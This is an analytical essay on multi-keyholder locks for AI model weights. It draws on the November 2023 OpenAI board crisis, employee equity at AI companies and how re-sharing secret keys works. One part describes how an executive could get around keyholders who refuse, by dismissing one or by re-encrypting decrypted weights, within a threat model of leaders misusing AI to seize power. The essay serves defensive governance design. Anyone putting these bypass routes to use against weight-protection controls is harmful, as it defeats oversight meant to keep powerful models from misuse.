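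Of the employees who spoke up and whose names became public, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Many said they would not speak up again. A keyholder has an easier task, because she does not have to collect evidence or go to the press, and refusing a bad request is part of her role. Even so, what employees know does not reliably predict what they will do about it.

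### Knowing the model and knowing the motive

Companies divide information among their staff, partly for security, so a keyholder may know little about another team's work. OpenAI's message board is an example. Anthropic's rule of least privilege has the same effect by design. A safety researcher who had never worked with the newest model might have little advantage over the trustee at 2 a.m.

Still, an employee knows whom to wake up and can tell whether the answer makes sense. The company could also help by giving its keyholders a right to see test results and open incidents, though each extra permission would make a keyholder's account more useful to a thief. Employment alone does not qualify someone as a keyholder. This matters when choosing among staff, but it is no reason to prefer outsiders, who know even less.

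Staff may also know a model well without knowing what the person who wants it will do. An honest chief executive and a dishonest one could send the same message at 2 a.m., and the model's test scores would not help staff tell them apart.

A keyholder can often check the stated reason for a request without having to judge the motive. If the chief executive has invented an attack to get access, the engineer will find no alerts and no colleagues working on it. Checking works less well when the reason is true but incomplete, because there is no lie to discover. An executive could use a real attack as cover, or could ask for sole access to a new model, as in Forethought's scenario. Staff can still offer the smallest access that serves the stated purpose, such as a logged session that ends in the morning. This barely hinders an honest executive and gives a dishonest one less than she wanted, though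 she may still do harm during the session.

### Speed and outsiders on call

A quick answer is useful only if it is right. If keyholders believe a false claim of an emergency, the faster they approve, the sooner a dishonest executive gets the weights. Claiming urgency is also a good way to discourage checking, so a rule that rewards fast approval would help the people the keys are meant to stop.

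The usual argument for speed is that it leaves more time for checking, which is true if the employee uses that time. With an hour to decide, an employee who sees the message after five minutes has 55 minutes to investigate, whereas a trustee who sees it after 50 has ten. A wrongful refusal is also easier to correct than a wrongful opening, because keyholders who refuse at 2 a.m. can change their minds at nine, with some harm done in between, but they can't recall a copy of the weights.

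Good preparation makes urgent openings of the weights rarer. Hugging Face concluded that, before an attack happens, defenders should choose and vet a capable model they can run themselves. An AI company could do the same by agreeing in advance which models its security team may use in an emergency, and on what terms. The chief executive would then have to explain in the message why those models were not enough.

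Outsiders could also be on call, as doctors are. Suppose a lock needs three of five keyholders, and each has the same independent chance of responding within an hour. If that chance is 90 percent, which might be realistic for staff on a night rota, at least three will respond about 99 percent of the time. If it is 50 percent, as it might be for trustees asleep at home, at least three will respond only half the time. Paying the trustees to keep a phone by the bed might raise each one's chance to 80 percent, and the group's to 94 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a rota could give outsiders most of the speed that staff offer.

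Knowledge is harder to supply. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies describe a new system's abilities and safeguards to selected people, including government agencies, before using it internally. According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators ongoing access like employees have. An evaluator with such access might understand the 2 a.m. request as well as the safety researcher would, and might have noticed the message board in May.

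The weakness of this arrangement is that the company decides what outsiders see. OpenAI set the dates of METR's investigation, agreed the questions, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions. METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol appeared only after OpenAI's communications and legal teams had approved it. In September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the incident.

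The fraud study points to a similar problem with outsiders who depend on a company for access. Auditors see a firm's internal records, yet they exposed fewer frauds than employees did. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15 percent of those whose clients' frauds came to light some other way. A briefed outsider may therefore face some of the same pressure as an employee while knowing less.

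## The 2023 letter backing OpenAI's ousted chief executive

Employees who understand a company's models may still side with the leader they are supposed to check. In the best-known example, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and within three days nearly all the staff had threatened to leave unless he came back. By the fifth day the company had reinstated him, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Several of those involved have since explained their actions under oath in a lawsuit against OpenAI by its co-founder Elon Musk, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

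### Five days in November

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and its directors owed their duty to the mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, ahead of any duty to investors. Three of the six directors worked at the company. Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

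The case against Altman came largely from his senior staff. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, gave Sutskever screenshots of messages, and he put them into a 52-page memo for the outside directors. In it he accused Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he kept the memo from Altman because Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear.

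On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document firing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). The board announced the decision on Friday, saying only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Brockman learned on a video call that he was no longer chairman and resigned as president the same day.

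By Saturday, lawyers for Microsoft, which invested a total of $13 billion in OpenAI, were drawing up papers for a new company that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. That weekend OpenAI's directors also discussed a merger with its rival Anthropic and considered giving the top job to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In testimony covered by Lopatto (2026), Toner called appointing him an option worth considering among difficult ones. Sutskever opposed the merger, and the talks soon ended.

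On Sunday, negotiations over Altman's return failed. The board said it stood by its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video service Twitch. Between that evening and Monday morning, Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages. Altman helped decide when to send the employees' letter supporting him, asking Murati whether it was time to send it to the board. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

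The letter became public on Monday, November 20. Microsoft had announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, and it promised a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted one. Murati's signature came first. Sutskever also signed, four days after he had voted for the dismissal, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in it.

Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo held out into Tuesday. Late that night OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on the board, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left it, and Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined. *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) credits Microsoft's job guarantee with forcing the board to give in.

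### What the signers threatened, and how many signed

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reprints the letter in full. The signers demanded that every director resign, that the board first appoint two new lead independent directors, and that it reinstate Altman and Brockman. They suggested Taylor and Will Hurd, a former OpenAI director, for the new seats. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, and would do so "imminently". Because they wrote "may", signing did not commit anyone to leaving.

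Most of the letter concerned how the board had behaved. The signers complained that the directors had given no specific examples to support their allegations, had negotiated in bad faith and had replaced Murati against the company's interests. They also objected to a director telling executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever later said the director was Toner, who was answering executives' warnings that OpenAI would not survive without Altman. The signers did not argue that the allegations against Altman were false.

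Published counts differ because people kept signing all day. Fortune's early coverage (2023) reported more than 500 signatures. WIRED's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* put the number at 738 of about 770 employees by 5:10 p.m. New York time. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), citing people with direct knowledge, gives 747 of 770, or 97 percent of the staff, by the end of Monday. That is the best final figure because it is the latest count with both a time and a total. Field's "more than 750" would raise the share only slightly, and the figure of 702 in some later analyses comes from a leaked copy that was already out of date.

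### Why they signed

Some signers trusted Altman. An engineer OpenAI hired in 2019 to work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, posted on Twitter as chelseavoss (2023) that Altman and Brockman had earned her trust "over and over and over again". Others, including Murati, signed without trusting him. She had criticized his management in writing in 2022. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports her testimony that he told one person one thing and another the opposite. She stood by her criticisms at the trial.

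Safety staff may have been less eager to sign than their colleagues. A forum commenter, in *Just to clarify*, checked the names on an OpenAI paper about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Of the nine people who still worked at OpenAI, five had signed, at a time when about 90 percent of all staff had. If each of the nine had independently had a 90 percent chance of signing, the chance of five or fewer signing would have been less than 1 percent. However, the co-authors may have decided together, the commenter looked at only one paper, and some of the other four may have signed later that day.

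Staff had a financial reason to want the crisis over, since Altman was dismissed during a planned sale of employees' shares. They also seemed able to afford to leave. In addition to Microsoft's offer, they had a promise from Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined his company. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella testified that hiring Altman, his team and the staff might have cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. Toner told the court that Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat far more credible and gave Altman more leverage.

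Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not worried about losing his own shares. His lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth at the time, but he told the court in May 2026 that his stake was then worth about $7 billion. His denial is hard to test, because if OpenAI had collapsed, anyone with shares in it would have lost that money too.

Fear for the company's survival is the motive for signing with the best direct evidence, because two signers gave it as their reason under oath. Sutskever testified that he had thought the company would be destroyed if he did not sign, as CTech reports. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for highly advanced AI, similarly feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to the Business Insider report *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. Both testified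 more than two years later, and Campbell was a witness for Musk, whose lawyers were attacking Altman. Her explanation made her signature in Altman's favor less awkward for that side. Still, her reasoning makes sense and shows how someone who cared about safety could sign.

These signers feared that OpenAI would fall apart without Altman, and the letter was a large part of that danger. Each new signature made a collapse more likely, which gave the next person a better reason to sign. An employee with doubts about Altman might have refused to sign when 50 colleagues had signed but agreed when 500 had.

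The board's failure to explain itself is also a well-supported explanation for the letter. Staff had a short announcement from the board and heard a great deal from Altman's side. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. Murati could have told staff more about the board's reasons, but Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her own complaints had influenced the decision. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. In testimony reported in WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, he blamed his fellow directors for rushing, for inexperience and for accepting poor legal advice.

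Toner gave her first long public account in May 2024, accusing Altman of repeated dishonesty (Fortune, 2024). By that September, only 41 of the 702 people on the leaked list had left OpenAI, according to an analysis reported by Sherwood News. This is weak evidence that a fuller explanation in 2023 would have changed few minds, because people can believe an accusation against their boss and still keep their jobs. Employees also faced a different choice by then, since Altman was firmly back in charge.

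Evidence of pressure from colleagues is circumstantial. According to Brockman's account, as summarized in Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*, staff canceled Thanksgiving plans and met in backyards to organize, and so many signed at once that the shared document briefly crashed. Fortune's reporter understood that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft the letter. An employee who hesitated to sign would have been going against friends, managers and investors.

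Fear of retaliation is plausible for a similar reason. As the count rose, not signing meant being one of the few who had not asked for the boss to return, when his return looked likely. Even senior people were wary of him. Sutskever's memo had a section on what he called subtle retaliation against Murati for her feedback. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* describes OpenAI's 2024 dismissal of the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who said the company had questioned him about his team's loyalty. His dismissal came after the letter, so it cannot have frightened anyone into signing.

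People readily admit to loyalty or concern for their company but rarely to giving in to pressure or fear, so the shortage of testimony about pressure or fear is poor evidence that neither played a part. The mix of motives matters for keyholders because each motive has a different remedy. Better information would help staff who signed because the board told them nothing, but not staff who were protecting their shares.

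Employees who trusted Altman, employees who wanted to sell shares and employees who feared for safety work all signed the same letter. Keyholders chosen for their varied views might therefore still all act the same way in a crisis.

### Managers and workers as allies

Economists described this kind of alliance before OpenAI existed. *Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control*, by Marco Pagano and Paolo Volpin (2005), argues that managers and workers are natural allies against a hostile takeover, in which an outsider buys a company against its managers' wishes.

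The manager enjoys running the company but owns little of it, so generous wages cost her almost nothing. She offers workers good pay under long-term contracts. This makes the company less attractive to a buyer, who hopes to profit by cutting costs and would have to honor the contracts. The workers expect a new owner to treat them worse, so they defend the manager by lobbying against the takeover and, if they own shares, refusing to sell them to the buyer.

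The argument assumes that the manager values her position highly and owns few shares, because high wages would cost a manager with a large stake her own money. It also assumes that workers earn more than they could get from the new owner or elsewhere. Pagano and Volpin therefore predict that wages are higher where managers own less of the company, and that wages fall after a takeover.

Tests of the theory have mostly concerned wages. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) found that wages rose, especially for white-collar workers, after US states passed laws that made takeovers harder. *Do Entrenched Managers Pay Their Workers More?* (Cronqvist and colleagues, 2009) matched Swedish listed companies with records of individual workers' pay. Chief executives with more control over their companies paid workers more, but the effect was weaker when they had a larger claim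 on the profits, as the theory predicts. The extra pay went disproportionately to employees near the chief executive in the hierarchy and to those near headquarters, where an AI company's safety staff usually work. These results support the theory's claim that protected managers pay workers more, but they do not show that the workers then defend those managers.

OpenAI's staff did defend their chief executive, and some of Pagano and Volpin's assumptions fit. Altman held no direct stake in the company at the time, and his employees had a great deal to lose. Other parts of the account fit badly. The staff's gains came from shares as well as wages, and the outsiders were nonprofit directors who had no plan to cut anyone's pay. Investors are the threat in Pagano and Volpin's account, but OpenAI's largest investor sided with Altman and the staff.

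*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, is a closer match. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic shielded their boards from shareholders but left them exposed to "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers with a large claim on future profits. It also argues that AI companies are especially vulnerable because they depend on scarce talent and on computing power from a few large firms. The chapter uses Altman's return as its example, so the episode illustrates the argument but is not an independent test of it.

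In both theories, workers defend a manager because they expect to gain, so neither predicts that they will help her with everything. A crime that could ruin the company would threaten those gains. The alliance should be weakest in the case that Forethought fears most, in which a leader uses AI to make employees unnecessary, but the employees would have to learn of the plan in time.

### From a signature to a key

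If 97 percent of a company's staff threaten to leave with their leader, it might seem easy for that leader to find a few who would unlock the model weights. Suppose OpenAI had drawn five keyholders by lot from its 770 employees and required any three of them to open the weights. Blocking a request would also have taken three keyholders. Only 23 employees had not signed the letter, so the chance of drawing three or more of them was about one in 4,500.

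But signing was a much smaller step than opening the weights for an unlawful purpose. The signers publicly asked for a chief executive's return and threatened to change jobs, both of which are legal. Signing did not require them to help Altman do anything. Some, like Campbell, thought they were protecting safety work. None of these justifications would apply to a secret request to strip a model of its safeguards, and the number of signatures does not show how many of the 747 would have granted such a request.

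The letter is better evidence about requests from someone whose authority is in dispute. Murati's messages with Altman show that, as interim chief executive, she had rehired him just after the board dismissed him. Suppose she had then asked staff keyholders to release a copy of the weights to Microsoft's new subsidiary to continue the work there. Many honest employees might have agreed, since she appeared to be in charge, most of the staff supported the purpose, and the board opposing it had not explained itself. A lock would need a written rule, agreed in advance, on who may make a request while the board and the executives are in conflict.

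Employees could also have used their keys against the board. If the directors had completed the merger with Anthropic, OpenAI's employees could have refused to hand over the weights. Whether that refusal would be wrongful or a welcome check on the board depends on one's view of the merger.

Signing the letter also differed from turning a key because one more signature, such as the 600th, hardly affected the outcome. *Amoral Drift* recounts an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that shareholders follow their consciences only as far as they feel responsible for the result. One person's vote in a large company decides almost nothing, so even decent shareholders may sell to a buyer who will do harm.

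A keyholder carries more of the responsibility, though how much depends on what she expects of the others. If three of five keyholders must agree, her answer decides the outcome only when exactly two of the other four agree. If she thinks each of them is as likely to agree as to refuse, the chance of this is 37.5 percent. If she thinks each is 90 percent likely to agree, the chance is only about 5 percent, and she may tell herself that the weights will be opened anyway. A company that wants its keyholders to feel responsible should therefore avoid telling them how the others have answered.

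Everyone could see the number of signatures on the OpenAI letter rising, whereas keyholders could answer separately and in private so that early approvals would not sway the rest. An employee who did not sign stood out, but refusing is part of a keyholder's role. However, a keyholder who refuses may be the only person preventing a chief executive from getting what he wants, while each of the 23 employees who did not sign had 22 others in the same position.

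Sutskever and Murati were more like keyholders than members of the crowd. Without Sutskever's vote, the other three directors would have been only half of the board. Murati's support could have made the decision look legitimate to the staff, and Toner testified that Murati waited to see which way the wind would blow without realizing that "she was the wind". Both knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone at the company. Both had taken a risk by acting against him in private, which supports the claim that insiders can resist a leader, but they had changed sides by Monday.

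A reversal like theirs would matter more among keyholders than it did for the board, because a keyholder who refuses at first and gives in days later has released the weights permanently. If a leader can repeat a refused request without limit, he only has to keep asking until the people who refused give in or leave.

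## Equity pay and the cost of refusing

Money is one reason a keyholder might give in. AI companies pay their staff largely in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, and a refusal that delays a product could lower the value of every employee's equity, including that of safety researchers.

### Options, vesting and the right to sell

AI companies mostly grant equity in two forms. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price, normally the share's value on the day of the grant. If the exercise price is $10 and the share rises to $83, the option is worth $73. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a whole share, so it keeps some value even if the price drops. Both usually vest over several years, so employees earn them in installments and normally lose any unvested equity if they leave early.

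Recent hires with options lose the most, proportionally, when the share price falls. If a share drops by 10 percent, from $83 to $74.70, an early employee's option with an exercise price of $3 falls in value from $80 to $71.70, or about 10 percent, while a recent hire's option with an exercise price of $60 falls from $23 to $14.70, or 36 percent.

Employees of a private company generally can't sell their shares until there is a tender offer, an arranged sale in which investors or the company buy shares at a set price. The company's leaders help decide when one takes place, so they have some control over when staff can sell. After a company lists on a stock exchange, staff can sell to anyone, but usually only once a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for some months, has expired. A listing weakens leaders' control over when staff can sell, but it also lets staff follow the share price every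 day.

### What staff at Anthropic and OpenAI hold

Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) counts 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion restricted stock units in the final prospectus. The $232.5 billion total averages $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees, before tax and the cost of exercising the options. The average exercise price is $2.91, so most of the options' value is profit. The stock units, worth about $85 billion, had not vested by the day of the listing.

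Few employees hold close to the average. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites Hill.com estimates that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million and 600 have more than $100 million. If that is right, the typical employee has about $10 million, which is still a great deal to have in one company.

Staff can't get most of this money yet. Those other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first trading day and can sell another 35 percent after Anthropic reports its 2026 results (Fore, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, 2026). The lock-up for most holders lasts up to 180 days, though it could end sooner, after the results for the first quarter of 2027 (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). Most ordinary staff must also sell through plans that fix their sales in advance and impose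 a 60-day wait (Huxiu, *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？*, 2026). A keyholder who expects to refuse a request next week therefore can't sell her shares first.

Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50 and closed at $81.91 on November 24 (Novaknown, *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened*, 2026). Over those four trading days, the average employee's holding lost about $15.6 million on paper. According to Huxiu, wealth advisers told reporters that many Anthropic employees are very confident in the company but want cash soon because they worry about such swings.

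OpenAI is still private, so its staff depend on tender offers to sell their shares. In August 2026 it completed a tender offer of about $7 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 李 in *IPO前再套现*, a report on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. In October 2025 more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, or just under $11 million each on average. According to a governance explainer by the blogger jeanne-s (2026), employees held about 25 percent of the company in March 2026, a stake that would be worth about $213 billion at the August valuation. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but may not list until 2027, as Сарычева reports in *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд*.

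### The sale that Altman's dismissal put at risk

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were planning to buy employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Thrive had not yet wired the money. It was proceeding on the assumption that Altman would return, and a person with knowledge of the deal said his absence could jeopardize it, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

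The staff had no other good way to sell. A week earlier, sellers were offering blocks of OpenAI's private shares at prices valuing the company at more than $100 billion. That market dried up on the day of the dismissal, with hundreds of millions of dollars of sales pending. Some investors also considered writing down their holdings to zero, though the newspaper thought this looked like a tactic to make the board resign.

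Suppose an employee had planned to sell $2 million of shares in the tender. If OpenAI had collapsed, she would have received nothing for them unless a new employer made up the loss. If it had survived without Altman, she could have kept her shares, but she could not have known when she would next be able to sell them or for how much.

Money was only one of several motives for the letter that nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed, and it is unknown how many would have signed without a pending share sale. A leader who wants keyholders to approve a request could make it just before a tender offer or the end of a lock-up, when refusing would seem most expensive. The leader wouldn't have to threaten anyone, because every employee would already know the date.

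### What one refusal could cost

Suppose a keyholder at a listed AI company has equity worth $10 million and a salary of $400,000. Her chief executive asks the keyholders to release a new model's weights to a partner that will run the model for customers. She refuses because she thinks the partner's security is poor, and the launch slips by a month.

The cost to her depends on how investors interpret the delay, and it is small if they think the company has only lost some sales. Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $3.7 billion a month (Kabir 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). Permanently losing a month of revenue would cost a company of that size about 0.25 percent of its $1.5 trillion value. Her share would be $25,000, or about three weeks' salary.

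If investors take the delay as a sign that the company is falling behind its rivals, the price could fall much further. A 10 percent drop would cost her $1 million, or two and a half years' salary. The table repeats the calculation for larger stakes, including one near Anthropic's average, and for a 27 percent drop, which is how far Anthropic's shares fell in their first four days of trading.

| Equity stake | Value falls 0.25% | Value falls 10% | Value falls 27% |
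|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $25,000 (3 weeks' salary) | $1 million (2.5 years) | $2.7 million (7 years) |
| $44 million | $110,000 (3 months) | $4.4 million (11 years) | $11.9 million (30 years) |
| $100 million | $250,000 (7.5 months) | $10 million (25 years) | $27 million (68 years) |

The salary is an assumption, and a higher one would make the losses smaller relative to pay. Kabir puts Anthropic's average compensation cost at about $107,000 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. At that rate, a loss of $1 million is about nine months' pay.

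The first column seems the most realistic for a delay of a month. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that safeguards against model theft had delayed its frontier training by more than a month, according to EconoTimes. Investors still paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 at which the company had marketed the stock. They might have paid more without the delay, but it did not deter them. A keyholder cannot be sure in advance how investors will react, though, and an executive who wants her approval has a strong incentive to describe the third column.

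These are also losses on paper. If the product ships a month late and the price recovers, a keyholder whose shares are in a lock-up has lost nothing, because she couldn't have sold during the dip. She loses money if the price stays down, or if a sale she scheduled months earlier falls during the dip.

Her refusal also may not change the outcome. If her answer has a 37.5 percent chance of being decisive, as in the earlier 3-of-5 example, and the value of her equity would fall by 10 percent, the expected cost of refusing is $375,000 instead of $1 million.

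A keyholder who refused would also cost her colleagues money. At Anthropic, a 10 percent fall in the company's value would take about $23 billion from the staff's options and units. Few of them would know why she had refused, and some might not forgive her. Even if she could easily afford her own loss, she might hesitate to impose one on them.

### Stock options and silence

Economists have studied whether equity keeps employees quiet about fraud, but they have not studied keyholders. The main work is *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* by Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal (*Journal of Accounting and Economics*, 2016), which looks at employees below the top executives. These employees often notice false accounts, and if the truth comes out, the share price falls and their options lose value.

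Call and colleagues studied companies accused of misreporting their finances. These companies granted ordinary employees more stock options during the alleged misreporting than they did in other years, and more than similar companies that had not been accused did. Among the accused companies, those that granted more options to ordinary employees during the alleged misreporting were more likely to avoid allegations by a whistleblower.

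The second result fits the idea that equity buys silence, and the first suggests that some executives may have bought it on purpose. Both results could have other explanations. Companies with inflated share prices may grant more options because options are a cheap way to pay people when the price is high. Companies that treat their staff generously may also have fewer angry employees, and angry employees may be more likely to report. Because the companies did not grant options at random, the comparisons cannot rule out these explanations. The study also covers only misreporting that somebody eventually alleged, so it leaves out any fraud that stayed hidden because nobody spoke up.

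The findings fit the higher rate of employee reporting that Dyck, Morse and Zingales found in health care, where the law can reward it. Together, the two studies suggest that equity can discourage employees from reporting, while rewards can encourage them to.

By the time an employee discovers a fraud, the company has already been damaged, and reporting the fraud makes the share price fall. A keyholder who refuses an improper request prevents the damage, so her equity loses value only if the refusal itself hurts the company, for example by delaying a launch. The study is therefore a better guide to what a keyholder would do after learning that the weights had already leaked, when speaking up would lower the share price, than to how she would answer a request.

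A chief executive who sets a keyholder's pay and expects to need her approval could give her a large new equity grant months beforehand, and it would look like a reward for good work. Any limit on keyholders' pay would therefore have to cover new grants as well as existing stakes.

Anthropic's governance seems to reflect the concern that a financial stake can distort judgment. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees who choose a majority of its directors as "financially disinterested". It also describes a class of stock for employees other than the founders that carries votes on limited matters but no economic rights. So the company already gives staff a stake that doesn't lose value when the share price falls, in addition to ordinary equity.

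### When a refusal protects the shares

Equity can also give keyholders a reason to refuse. If an executive used a guardrail-free model to commit a serious crime and the public found out, customers might leave, governments might shut the company down, and a keyholder with $10 million in shares might lose all of it.

If refusing would certainly cost 0.25 percent of the company's value, and exposure of the crime would cut that value in half, approving is worse for the key holder's shares when the chance of exposure is more than 0.5 percent, or one in 200. If refusing would cost 10 percent, the chance of exposure would have to be more than 20 percent. The smaller loss is more likely when a request is plainly criminal and has little to do with any product, so refusing would probably serve both her financial interest and her conscience.

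This argument works only for abuses that come to light while someone can still punish the company. Forethought's worst case is a seizure of power that succeeds. Shares in a company whose leaders had taken over a government might rise in value, or might become worthless if those leaders could ignore property rights. A keyholder can't predict which, and a leader could promise her that she would benefit.

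Executives have the same interest in avoiding ruin. According to Fore, each of Anthropic's seven founders has a stake worth about $20 billion, so a chief executive tempted to misuse a model would have far more to lose than any keyholder. If that were enough to stop every leader, the weights would not need a lock. Equity also would not deter a leader who cares more about power than money.

### Shares promised to charity

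Some staff have promised part of their equity to charity, which might make them seem less tempted by money. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its equity donation program, according to Canelakes. The company matches pledges three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, at a share price of roughly $95. At that price, the options and units that staff hold would be worth about $266 billion, so the pledges are small next to what employees keep.

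A pledge also removes less of the incentive than it appears to. Suppose the keyholder with $10 million has pledged $2 million of it, and Anthropic matches her three to one, so her charities can expect $8 million. If the share price falls by 10 percent, she loses $800,000 of her own money and her charities lose another $800,000. If she values the charities' money as much as her own, she now counts the fall as a $1.6 million loss, compared with $1 million before the pledge.

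Someone who plans to donate the money from her shares to malaria prevention may find it easier to approve a doubtful request, because she can tell herself that a higher share price will help save lives. I think this is a real risk with idealistic staff, since people notice and distrust their selfish motives more easily than their generous ones. Employees could avoid the problem by giving their shares away at once and letting the charity sell them, but *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring.

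Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Canelakes points out that Anthropic describes these pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders own the shares until they give them away.

Selling shares reduces an employee's financial dependence on the company more than pledging them does. An OpenAI employee who sold $11 million of shares in 2025 and put the money in an index fund can risk angering her chief executive. She probably still owns shares, which may have risen in value since, but a fall in their price no longer affects the money she has taken out. A company could therefore reduce the pressure on its keyholders by letting them sell early and widely, if investors and securities law allow it.

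### Where the pull is strongest

Equity most distorts a keyholder's judgment of ordinary commercial requests, such as loading weights for a launch before the tests are finished or lending a model to a large customer with weak security. Granting such a request plausibly raises the share price and breaks no obvious law, while the possible harm is uncertain and falls mostly on outsiders. Since reasonable people could approve these requests, a keyholder may never notice that her shares are swaying her toward approval.

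Equity would put all staff keyholders under the same pressure not to refuse at the same time, while outside keyholders without shares wouldn't feel it. Raising the threshold from two staff members to four does little to reduce this pressure if all four are waiting for the same lock-up to end.

Helping an executive spy on a politician would bring the company no revenue and could destroy it, so everyone involved who owns shares has a financial reason to oppose it. But the executive would probably give an ordinary business reason for the request, as in Forethought's scenario, and staff with $10 million in company stock would think it sounded good for the share price.

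## Dismissal, exit terms and the power to replace a keyholder

Dismissal can single out the one keyholder who refused, and it can cost her more than a fall in the share price, which costs every employee money. An average Anthropic employee who left on the day of the listing would normally have forfeited roughly $16 million in unvested stock units, whereas a 10 percent fall in the share price would have cost her about $4.4 million.

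A dismissal also changes the group of keyholders. Whether that makes it possible to unlock the weights depends on who controls re-sharing, the step that issues a new set of key shares when a keyholder leaves.

### How a company can remove a refusal

Suppose the weights need three of five keyholders, and the chief executive asks for a copy. Two agree and three refuse, so the weights stay locked. If the company runs the re-sharing itself, the chief executive needs to replace only one of the three:

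1. The company dismisses one keyholder who refused, and the IT department closes her accounts, as it would for anyone who leaves.
2. The program that issued the original shares creates a new set and gives her place to someone the chief executive has chosen.
3. The chief executive repeats the request. The newcomer agrees, and so do the two who agreed before.

A company could replace a keyholder in an afternoon by splitting the key again and issuing new shares, without asking the remaining keyholders about the newcomer. This works if the program that split the key kept it or can rebuild it. If the company doesn't have the key but the model is in service, it can take the decrypted weights from a server, encrypt them under a new key and split that key among people it prefers. The old shares would then open only an old file that the company no longer needs.

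Alternatively, the old keyholders can re-share the key themselves, which takes as many of them as opening the weights does. The earlier example with small numbers shows how they can do this without anyone seeing the key. The key was 7, any two of the three holders could recover it, and their shares were 10, 13 and 16, with all arithmetic modulo 17. Holder 2 leaves and a newcomer takes her place.

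1. Holders 1 and 3 multiply their shares by fixed numbers that depend only on which positions are taking part, here 10 and 8. Holder 1 gets 100, which is 15 modulo 17, and holder 3 gets 128, which is 9. These two pieces add up to 24, or 7, but neither holder shows his piece to anyone.
2. Each hides his piece in a new line with a random slope. Holder 1 picks 15 + 4x and holder 3 picks 9 + 3x.
3. Each sends one height of his line to every member of the new group. Holder 1's line gives 2, 6 and 10, and holder 3's gives 12, 15 and 1.
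4. Each member adds the two numbers received. The new shares are 14, 4 and 11.

Those shares lie on the line 7 + 7x, so any two of them still give the key, 7. Holder 2's old share of 13 is useless with the new ones, and combining it with holder 1's new share gives 15. But if holder 1 has kept his old share of 10, he and the dismissed holder can still recover the key together, so the remaining holders have to destroy their old shares.

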